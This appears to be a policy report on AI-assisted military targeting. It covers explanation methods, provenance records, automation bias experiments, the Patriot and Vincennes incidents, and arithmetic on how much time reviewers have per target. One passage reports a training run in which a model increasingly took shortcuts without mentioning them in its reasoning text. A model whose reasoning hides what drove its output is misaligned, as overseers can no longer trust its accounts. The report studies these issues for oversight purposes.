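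Suppose a model gives the average site in the port a score of 0.15 and the cold store 0.75. SHAP might attribute +0.35 to the database label "naval storage", +0.20 to the detected launcher, +0.10 to the intercepted call and −0.05 to nearby houses. This is useful because it shows how much the score depends on the label, and a careful officer might check it. But the values don't show whether the label is true or how old it is. Different methods can also give contradictory explanations of the same output. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) mentions this as one suggested reason why explanations have disappointed.

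Software can also retrieve the most similar past case with the same label, or with a different one. An analyst might reconsider after seeing that the vehicle closely resembles a refrigerated lorry from last year. In a medical example, Guo and colleagues calculated that similar cases alone carried more useful information than LIME or SHAP weights did, though far less than the patient's full data. The method depends on how the software measures similarity and whether people labelled the past cases correctly. If Lavender's training data listed rescue workers as Hamas operatives, a similar past case could be one of those rescue workers.

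A confidence score does not give the reasons for an assessment. Even when scores are well calibrated, they cannot show which of ten assessments scored at 80 percent are wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment in which, for this reason, scores helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. Some systems show a probability for every possible answer, which at least reveals the second most likely one. This would not help in the cold store example, because "refrigerated lorry under repair" is not among the model's labels.

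Source citations let the reader go back to the original document. Palod and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources and visible inconsistencies made people less likely to rely on a language model's wrong answers, whereas explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. However, citations don't show what the model ignored. For example, a summary of reports on the cold store could cite nine of them correctly and omit the two about fishermen.

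Many language models also write out steps before they answer, but this text can omit what drove the output. In a small Google training run that was not part of any production model, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, the model discussed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Companies often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out more. Palod and colleagues also cite research that found only a loose link between correct reasoning text and correct answers.

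Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require the reasoning text to be faithful as well as readable, and require suppliers to declare any limits on interpretability. Suppliers could declare those limits today, but certifying that reasoning text is faithful is much harder, because a tester would need some other way to find out what drove the answer.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

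On average, explanations don't seem to help users much. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations brought no significant improvement. But the effect can differ greatly between tasks, so Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments to find out where explanations had helped.

In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Showing them heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The results probably differ because people are bad at spotting deception but already good at reading sentiment, so explanations could do little to improve their judgments of sentiment.

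The hotel experiment also included a heatmap that highlighted words at random, which raised accuracy by 7 points. The margins of error for the real and random highlights overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the explanation's content, perhaps from people reading the review more closely.

Cohen and colleagues gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in three steps. The students got 37 percent right on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after also seeing a heatmap or a written explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last step, when their accuracy had stopped improving. In a larger experiment with 100 students, no kind of explanation did significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

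The result was the opposite for verbal logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Eighty students answered ten questions each with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5 percent, and those who also saw a human expert's explanation scored 55.5 percent. Those who saw the AI's own written explanation with its answer scored 72.5 percent, and were the only group to beat the AI's 60 percent.

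This is the best result for explanations in any of these experiments, but even the best group corrected no more than half of the AI's mistakes. The result also does not readily apply to intelligence summaries, because a summary, unlike a logic question, does not contain everything a reader needs to check it. If a five-line summary of eleven reports leaves out two of them, a reader cannot discover this from the summary alone, however carefully they read it.

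Palod and colleagues showed 125 high school graduates AI answers to very hard science and mathematics problems, with one of five kinds of support. Participants mostly could not check the answers, half of which were wrong. They earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
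| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Showing the full reasoning text left acceptance of wrong answers at 54 percent, so the figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that it had the same effect. People accepted the fewest wrong answers, 47 percent, when they saw arguments on both sides, but with only about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, the drop from 54 percent could easily be chance. Two-sided arguments would still be easy to try on target files. Software could print the best case that the cold store is civilian beside the best case that it is military.

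Explanations can only help people who read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats and found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. The 283 participants in the analysis predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 percent of those who received it missed it. Skipping that explanation was reasonable enough, because the case was easy and the AI agreed with their first choice. Across the experiment, participants spent less than five seconds on the step with the explanation in 44.8 percent of cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them.

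When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. Written explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent, but they would have done about as well by always accepting the AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

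If officers read in the same way, explanations will help least when everyone already agrees. An officer who expects a naval building and sees the words "naval storage" has little reason to open the explanation, so an outdated label can easily go unnoticed.

All of these tasks were civilian, and the participants had at most a small payment at stake. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which concerns the operators of drones under cyberattack, notes the same limitation in earlier research, most of which took place in low-risk settings. Officers know their subject and understand the consequences of a mistake, so they may read more carefully than volunteers do, but they are also busier. The percentages shouldn't be applied to a targeting cell, but they are reason enough to test explanations on officers before relying on them.

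### One target, two records

The two records below are invented and describe the same cold store. A commander might first see this:

| Target | Assessment | Confidence | Priority | Expected civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold store, north quay | Naval storage; missile launcher present | 83% | 3 of 60 | Low |

A record with provenance would break the assessment into separate claims:

| Claim | Source and date | Conflicting evidence | Missing checks |
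|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a missile launcher | One drone image, five hours old. Model score 83%. An analyst confirmed the label from the same image | None on file | A second angle; heat or radio signals |
| The building is naval storage | One database entry, eight years old | Two reports of fishermen queuing for ice before dawn | Recent imagery; public maps and business listings |
| The phone call concerns the vehicle | One intercepted call from yesterday. Software linked it because the phone was within 300 metres | Other phones were also within 300 metres | The caller's identity |
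| Few civilians are there at night | A standard assumption about storage buildings | The same two reports | Observation overnight |

The assessment and the score have not changed, but the commander can now see that the 83 percent applies only to the vehicle and that nothing recent supports the description of the building. The analyst's confirmation is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because she and the model used the same image. The obvious order is to watch the quay until morning.

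The last column is the hardest to produce because software can report a check as missing only if somebody has decided in advance which checks a building needs. The source column can mislead users. If three reports describe the building as naval but all took that description from the same database entry, a simple list will show four sources where there is only one. The record must therefore trace each claim back to the original observation, which requires every system along the way to pass on where its information came from.

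### Sources or explanations?

A commander who has time for only one of the two should usually choose the sources. Guo and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain why. Let *R* be the average payoff that an ideal decision-maker would achieve by choosing the best action for whatever information is available. If software computes an explanation from nothing but the model's inputs and its output, then

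*R*(inputs, output, explanation) = *R*(inputs, output)

The explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader, who could have worked it out alone. Real readers are not ideal, so explanations could help people spot deceptive hotel reviews. A commander also rarely sees all the inputs, so a good explanation may draw attention to a report that the summary left out. The result limits what explanations can reveal, but doesn't prove that they are useless. If the model never received the date of the database entry, no heatmap or feature weight computed from its inputs can reveal that the entry is eight years old. A provenance record can reveal this because it brings in facts from outside the model.

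A commander can also act on provenance, by ordering a new photograph if the existing one is old or looking for another source if there is only one. Officers have long judged sources by their age and reliability, so they don't need training in machine learning to see why an old entry is weak. It is much less clear what a commander should do when the system's explanation points to a bright patch on a tarpaulin.

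The main weakness of this argument is that provenance doesn't reveal misreadings. The model may have mistaken a lorry for a launcher even if the drone image is ten minutes old and comes from a good camera. A heatmap probably wouldn't help the commander much either, but the image itself might, especially if a second analyst looked at it without knowing the model's label. Model explanations are more useful to developers, who can use heatmaps to discover that a detector responds to snow instead of vehicles and fix it before anyone relies on it.

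A commander can reasonably rely on a narrow detector without an explanation of how it works if it has performed well in similar conditions. Soldiers have always relied on things they cannot explain, such as dogs that find explosives, once tests have shown that they work. Test results are not enough for a claim like "this building is naval storage", because the database entry behind it may be out of date even if the model has a perfect test record.

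Language models make it harder to trace where a statement came from. Software can record which eleven reports went into a summary, but it cannot easily record which of them shaped a particular sentence. The model can add a citation to its own sentence, but it generates the citation too, so the citation can be wrong. A safer design would have ordinary software copy the relevant passage from the report and place it beside the sentence for the reader to compare. Readers could then spot an invented convoy, but not the omission of the fishermen unless the software also listed the reports that the summary never used.

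Intelligence agencies may object that such a record could expose an informant or a method of interception, but much of what a commander needs is less sensitive. For example, a note reading "One human source, nine months old, no second source" usually won't identify anyone, and it is enough to show that the claim is weak. The agency can restrict the full file to people with the right clearance, although lawyers and legislators without clearance still won't be able to see it.

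Commanders may also ignore the record. Before the war with Iran, they reportedly ignored the database warnings, which were a crude form of provenance. A line in the school's own file showing how many years had passed since anyone established what the building was might have been harder to dismiss than a general warning about old data.

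## Do officers notice when the system is wrong?

A record of where each claim came from helps only if the officer reading it is prepared to doubt the software. Officers can trust software too much, which is called automation bias, or reject its advice even when it is good, which is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias could lead an officer to strike the cold store because the software misidentified it as a target. Algorithm aversion could lead an officer to ignore a correct warning that fishermen are queuing outside it.

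Automation bias leads to two types of mistake. Some staff reportedly made an error of omission at Minab, when they expected a warning and none came. In an error of commission, a person acts on a system's wrong advice.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort, and most of that effort is wasted if the system is usually right. Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, knew that drivers using the company's Autopilot were supposed to watch the road. Yet after testing it in 2016, he admitted in an email that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in messages and calls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses this story to show how quickly people come to trust a good system.

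Whole organisations can also trust a faulty system. The British Post Office prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches because a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, showed money missing. Managers were not short of time, but they found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong.

A more accurate system may not reduce this problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If only one file in a thousand contains a mistake, a reviewer may approve hundreds in a row and will probably expect the next one to be fine too, whereas finding a mistake in every tenth file gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking.

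The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot. Developers tend to fix the obvious failures first, so a mature system no longer labels a cow as a tank, but it may still label a refrigerated lorry as a launcher. Reviewers can reasonably check a system less as it makes fewer mistakes, but this becomes dangerous if they relax more than the improvement justifies, or if the few remaining mistakes are lethal.

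### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

The largest experiment on this question in a military setting used members of the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

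They began with five practice rounds, without a time limit, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Ten real rounds followed, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and something partly or completely hid some of the features. After each answer, most participants received a suggestion and could change their minds. The researchers varied three things at random:

- **Who gave the advice.** It came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
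- **How well tested the adviser was.** The description mentioned either "extensive testing and training" or testing that was still under way.
- **Whether the advice was right.** Participants did not know this.

These combinations make eight treatments. In a ninth, the control, participants got no advice and could not revise their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected knowledge of AI to have a nonlinear effect, because people who know a little about a subject are often the most overconfident. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer 20 percent of the time when the advice came from an AI. The rate rose to 25 percent in the middle of the index and fell to 16 percent at the top.

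If this is right, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to defer to it than no introduction. But there is little evidence about people who know a lot about AI. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. The statistical models also explain very little of the variation in who switched, so a person's knowledge of AI is a poor predictor of whether they will switch.

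Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, either, because half of the advice was right. Participants got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and a person who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice. The participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. Among them, those with the least AI background used the algorithm's advice accurately about half the time, while those with the most did so nearly 70 percent of the time.

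Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched to an AI's answer more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. This is encouraging for armies with experienced analysts, as long as the analysts' confidence is justified.

### Cadets against civilians

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer for themselves.

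| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The bottom row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Its rates are about twice as high as the simple percentages because it leaves out the rounds in which the advice was right. Those rounds make up about half of the 516 and the 1,592, and nobody could follow wrong advice in them, which lowers the simple percentages to 3.9 and 9.0. The regression's rates, 8.3 and 18.2 percent, are more useful for judging human review. They mean that when the AI was wrong, about one cadet in twelve and nearly one civilian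 in five switched to its answer.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets reject good advice about as often as civilians do, and that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups. The arithmetic doesn't support this. The advice was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, so counting all 229 refusals as aversion would mean that cadets rejected good advice almost nine times out of ten. But cadets had got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so in most of those 229 rounds they had probably given the right answer already, the AI agreed, and there was nothing to switch to. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer, so how often cadets turn down good advice remains unknown.

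The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is a more robust result, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be responsible, but a person's AI background made no detectable difference in their regression. The cadets were also much better at the task than the civilians, who got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right. The regression adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups differ in other ways too: the cadets attended one American academy, the civilians came from nine countries, and chatbots became part of everyday life in the three years between the surveys.

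Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when testing was still under way (4.6 percent), while civilians barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested adviser makes sense if the description is true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" advice was wrong just as often, so cadets who relied on the label gained nothing from it. An officer using Maven similarly depends on someone else's account of how well the software works.

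The study's conditions were still very different from those in a targeting cell. The participants were students who earned very little course credit, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. They had seconds to look at a drawing, nothing was at stake, and no commander was waiting for more targets. The design could not test errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

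That gap matters a great deal after Minab, and it would be fairly easy to fill. Researchers could give officers twenty target files and software that flags out-of-date intelligence but misses two of the old entries. If officers working without the software found those two entries more often, the difference would be the effect of expecting a warning. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which gives some reason to think organisations neglect this kind of mistake.

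### What senior officers say they trust

Higher-ranking officers sound cautious about AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) gave officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges nine scenarios each in October 2023 and asked them to rate their trust in a new AI-enabled technology in an imagined large war. The scenarios varied at random in nine respects, including the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust by itself.

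On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Officers trusted systems that shared control with a human (0.68) more than fully autonomous ones (0.59). Trust fell to 0.47 in scenarios with the most civilian deaths and rose with international regulation.

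These attitudes are desirable in people who approve strikes, but the study measured what officers said, not whether they could catch a mistake. McNeill would probably have given sensible answers to a questionnaire about Autopilot. The scenarios also stated the system's precision, a figure that an officer looking at a label such as "naval facility" usually doesn't have.

Officers trust a system more if it is precise and if a human shares control of it. But Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check very accurate systems less carefully. A commander may therefore trust an assessment because an analyst has reviewed it, even though the analyst reviewed it only lightly because the system is so often right.

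### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot is a weapon, not a decision support system, and in its automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. But the shootdowns remain one of the best-documented cases of people failing to supervise software.

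In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, says the mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. After apparent successes against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army became confident enough to rely on it, and reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, and an investigator told him after the 2003 accidents that he had predicted everything that happened.

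In the first accident, the software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew treated it as a threat to themselves. This was an error of commission. Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system without question, according to research cited in the CSET paper by Kahn and colleagues. That trust was especially dangerous because aircraft flights far outnumbered missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of the war saw nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft flights. If Patriot had misidentified only one flight in a thousand, it would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four for every real attack.

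Before the F-18 accident, commanders had added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready was enough to fire it. The missile found the F-18 while searching for the nonexistent target.

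The officer had either forgotten what the software would do next or had never known, so calling this automation bias is a little too simple. Ding (2024) doesn't deny that people made mistakes, but argues that better training and organisation alone could not have prevented accidents like these, because they grew out of decisions made while contractors were developing the software with too little contact with its users. A person can supervise a system properly only if its designers have provided good points at which to intervene, and Hawley says that Patriot's automatic mode had few of them.

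### The airliner that was climbing

Officers can also reach the wrong conclusion when the system's data is accurate. On 3 July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The ship's AEGIS system had collected accurate data on the aircraft. But the crew concluded that a slow, climbing airliner was flying at the speed of a fighter and descending to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

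The official inquiry contradicts some later accounts, including both papers by Kahn and colleagues, which say that AEGIS correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. In an endorsement included in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, wrote that AEGIS was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". A sailor identified it as an F-14 after picking up a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield, where it may have detected a different aircraft.

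The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later the captain decided to fire. Three others supported the report, but investigators could not establish that they had reached this conclusion independently. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude alone had determined the captain's decision.

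Nothing in Crowe's account suggests that anyone on board distrusted AEGIS, although the case is often cited as an example of algorithm aversion. The crew expected an attack. They had intelligence warning of one that weekend, they were already fighting Iranian gunboats, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to the airfield from which the airliner took off. Once somebody had called the aircraft an F-14, they expected to see it descend. Crowe recommended that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which suggests that the crew had to work this out from changing numbers. He was defending both the crew and an expensive system, so his judgment that nobody was culpable deserves some caution. His technical description of AEGIS is more credible, because it removes an excuse for the crew.

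A Patriot crew needed to question the software more, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* needed to recheck the software's data. Telling officers to be more sceptical of AI may therefore prevent disasters like the first but make disasters like the second more likely. However, the two cases are only a partial guide to targeting software. Both systems followed rules that engineers had written by hand, and both crews had minutes or less to defend themselves, whereas a planner choosing a building from a database can usually wait a day.

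### How many errors get past a reviewer

A little arithmetic shows how the software and the person checking it combine. If *e* is the share of assessments that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, then

share of assessments that are wrong after review = *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and describes 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors misses 20. The next two rows show what happens if developers cut the software's errors to a fifth.

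| Wrong descriptions | Share the reviewer catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 20 | 20% | 16 |

Only 4 errors remain if the reviewer stays as careful as before, but 16 remain if the catch rate drops to 20 percent because mistakes have become so rare, which erases most of the benefit of the better software. These figures are invented, and no published study gives a catch rate for officers who review AI-proposed targets. Haste would presumably lower the catch rate further.

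Reviewers also reject correct descriptions by mistake. If a reviewer rejects 5 percent of the 900 correct descriptions, the commander loses 45 valid targets. A commander who wants more targets will notice those losses at once, while an error the reviewer misses may not be discovered until after the strike, if ever. Reviewers are therefore mostly under pressure to reject fewer descriptions.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer is able to catch any error. This fails when the reviewer and the software rely on the same bad data. Let *d* be the share of errors that come from data they both use, and suppose that the reviewer catches none of these:

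share of assessments that are wrong after review = *e* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*)]

Suppose 40 of the original 100 errors come from out-of-date database entries and the other 60 are misread images. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the misread images, leaving 12, but none of the database errors, so 52 errors remain rather than 20. A second, equally careful reviewer who consults the same database reduces the total only to about 42. If both reviewers could catch 80 percent of every type of error and worked independently, only 4 would remain.

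Requiring more approvals therefore does little to protect a building like the school at Minab, where one reviewer after another could read the same wrong entry and agree with it. A single check against a public map would do more, because it brings in data that the software and the reviewers haven't already used. Testing can also make review look more reliable than it is. If trainers measure reviewers by planting misread images in an exercise, they will find a catch rate of 80 percent and expect only 20 errors to get past reviewers in a real campaign.

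The aircraft experiments have a similar limitation, because they count automation bias only when a person changes a right answer to a wrong one. If someone had already called a friendly aircraft an enemy and the AI agreed, the round did not count, though the answer was still wrong.

### Forgetting how to do the job

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors over the years. On 1 June 2009, ice on an Air France airliner over the Atlantic made its speed readings disagree, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots put the plane into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and did not recover before it hit the sea. A stall warning sounded, but there were so many other alerts that the crew had great difficulty understanding what was happening. Automation had protected pilots so well that they had little experience of stalls, and the CSET paper reports a concern that they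 had lost some of their skill as a result.

Automation has made flying much safer overall, so it can be worth using even when people lose a skill as a result. Analysts, for example, don't need to work out an aircraft's range by hand. Losing a skill matters more when people are supposed to catch the software's mistakes and need that skill to do it. An analyst learns to recognise a refrigerated lorry by studying many vehicles closely, and software that labels them all in advance removes most of that practice.

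Armies can speed up the loss of expertise by assuming that good software reduces the need for experts. Israel's Unit 8200 cut its Arabic specialists while its tools still misinterpreted slang, and the US Army reduced the training of Patriot crews after 1991. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if a person is sitting at the console. After the 2003 accidents, the Army began to teach crews how to question Patriot's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and Hawley was no longer sure what training would be adequate for such a job.

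Newer staff may never have learned to do the work without the system. An analyst who joined after her unit adopted Maven could spend three years confirming labels without building a target file from raw intelligence. Her record might look excellent because the labels were usually right and she usually agreed with them. Her commander could not tell from that record whether she would notice a wrong label.

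## Is there time to check?

An analyst who still has the skill to catch a wrong label also needs time to use it. She may be able to tell a refrigerated lorry from a missile launcher if she has ten minutes with the original images, but she may have only two before the next file is due. Armed forces buy AI largely to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, so analysts may get better tools but less time to question what those tools show.

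### Why armed forces want speed

A mobile launcher can park, fire and drive away within minutes. A staff that takes an hour to confirm what it is will probably bomb an empty field. If the launcher is firing at a base, people there may also die because of the delay. Destroying a launcher sooner also prevents any attacks it could have made later.

The broader argument is that an opponent may decide faster. Officers often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The Conversation's *Israel's AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza* explains that the side that completes the loop faster can outmanoeuvre the other, so armies try not to slow decisions with too much deliberation. Analysts cited in The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* credit Delta and similar platforms with cutting the time for some Ukrainian decisions from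 hours to under 30 minutes. Ukraine did not choose the pace of that war, and a slower staff would have lost soldiers and ground.

This argument applies less well to Iran. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, said on the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that Iran immediately gave up the conventional fight. It relied on thousands of cheap drones that, as far as anyone could tell, carried no AI. The US had good reasons to hit launchers quickly, but it wasn't competing against an Iranian headquarters that could make decisions faster. Planners who make the argument are usually thinking of China.

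Shanahan also worries that each side's use of AI pushes the other to use more. In unofficial talks, Chinese participants tell him that all they hear about is how much AI the US is using against Iran. They assume that the US will do the same everywhere, even with nuclear weapons, and conclude that China has to keep up. If their government reaches the same conclusion, the US's own speed will have caused some of the pressure on American officers to decide faster.

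### How approval becomes a formality

Critics worry that software speeds up the supply of targets much more than it speeds up the people who check them. They rarely claim that officers will stop signing off on targets. Suppose 20 reviewers are always on duty and each needs 30 minutes per target. Together they can check 960 targets a day. If software proposes 2,000 a day, the backlog grows by 1,040 daily, and the commander has to add reviewers, leave targets waiting or shorten the check. Shortening the check is the easiest option, and it can be done without an announcement.

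Shanahan, who does not oppose military AI, said that in his experience staff finish the prepared target list about two weeks into every American conflict and then start hearing "find more targets, get more targets". He fears that they will then rubber-stamp what the software finds. He also questioned the boast of a thousand targets a day, since ten well-chosen ones might achieve more. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, said that faster targeting makes it harder to be certain who the target is and to limit harm to bystanders.

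Congress heard this argument on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of a House human rights body. The hearing page, Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
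- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston, an ethicist who has flown Predator drones for the Air Force

Witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Some of their organisations had already gone further. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains* reports that Amnesty helped lead more than 200 groups in demanding that governments and companies stop deploying AI in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

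The claim that approval may not be enough is modest, and the backlog example shows how approval could fall short. A moratorium needs a stronger argument, because it would slow the response to a launcher that is firing as well as the bombing of a building that could wait a week. No serving Pentagon official was on the witness list, so the hearing was a poor source on how long reviews in Iran had actually taken.

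### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The US military publishes how many targets it strikes but not how long anyone spent checking them. Defense One took its figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury from military fact sheets and statements. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* gives the two-day total. Later totals come from successive editions of US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The daily rates below are rough because most of the totals are minimums.

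| Period | Total by the end | New targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 1,250+ | 250 |
| Days 3 to 13 | About 6,000 | About 430 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 11,000+ | About 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 13,000+ | About 220 |

The first day was exceptional. The average over the whole period was about 340 a day, and the pace slowed as the war went on. Checking did not necessarily become easier. If Shanahan's account of earlier wars holds for this one, the later targets included more that staff had only just found, whose files were thinner than those prepared over years.

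*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. In the corps' exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that had handled urgent targets in Iraq. Kahn and colleagues add that the corps cut its time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100.

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the older cell was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history, which makes the comparison impressive. But in an exercise, there is no real school beside the naval base, so a careless check does no harm and may go unnoticed.

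The stated goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Many tactical decisions are minor, such as which unit should look at something next. Seventy-two seconds may be plenty for those, but it would be far too little to find out what a building is used for.

### Twenty-nine minutes per target

How many people reviewed the Iranian targets is not public, but simple arithmetic shows what different staffing levels would allow. If *n* reviewers are on duty at all times, *T* is the number of targets per day and *k* is the number of people who must check each target, then

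minutes per check = (*n* × 1,440) / (*T* × *k*)

The 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, the published tempo gives these results:

| Targets per day | One person checks each | Three people check each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, as on the first day | 29 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| 340, the average over 38 days | 85 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 220, as in the last nine days | 131 minutes | 44 minutes |

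Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts, and the formula doesn't account for breaks. If the command had only 20 reviewers in all, each working 12 hours a day, every figure in the table would halve.

Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that 1,000 strikes a day leaves about 70 seconds for each decision. The exact figure is 86 seconds, and it assumes that one person decides on every strike, one after another, without sleeping. This is closer to a commander's position than to the staff's. Shanahan said that a three-star officer usually gives the approval and relies on a team of professionals, so the conversation about each target may be very brief. That is reasonable if the team has done its work, but the commander's approval then adds little checking, and the staff have to catch the errors.

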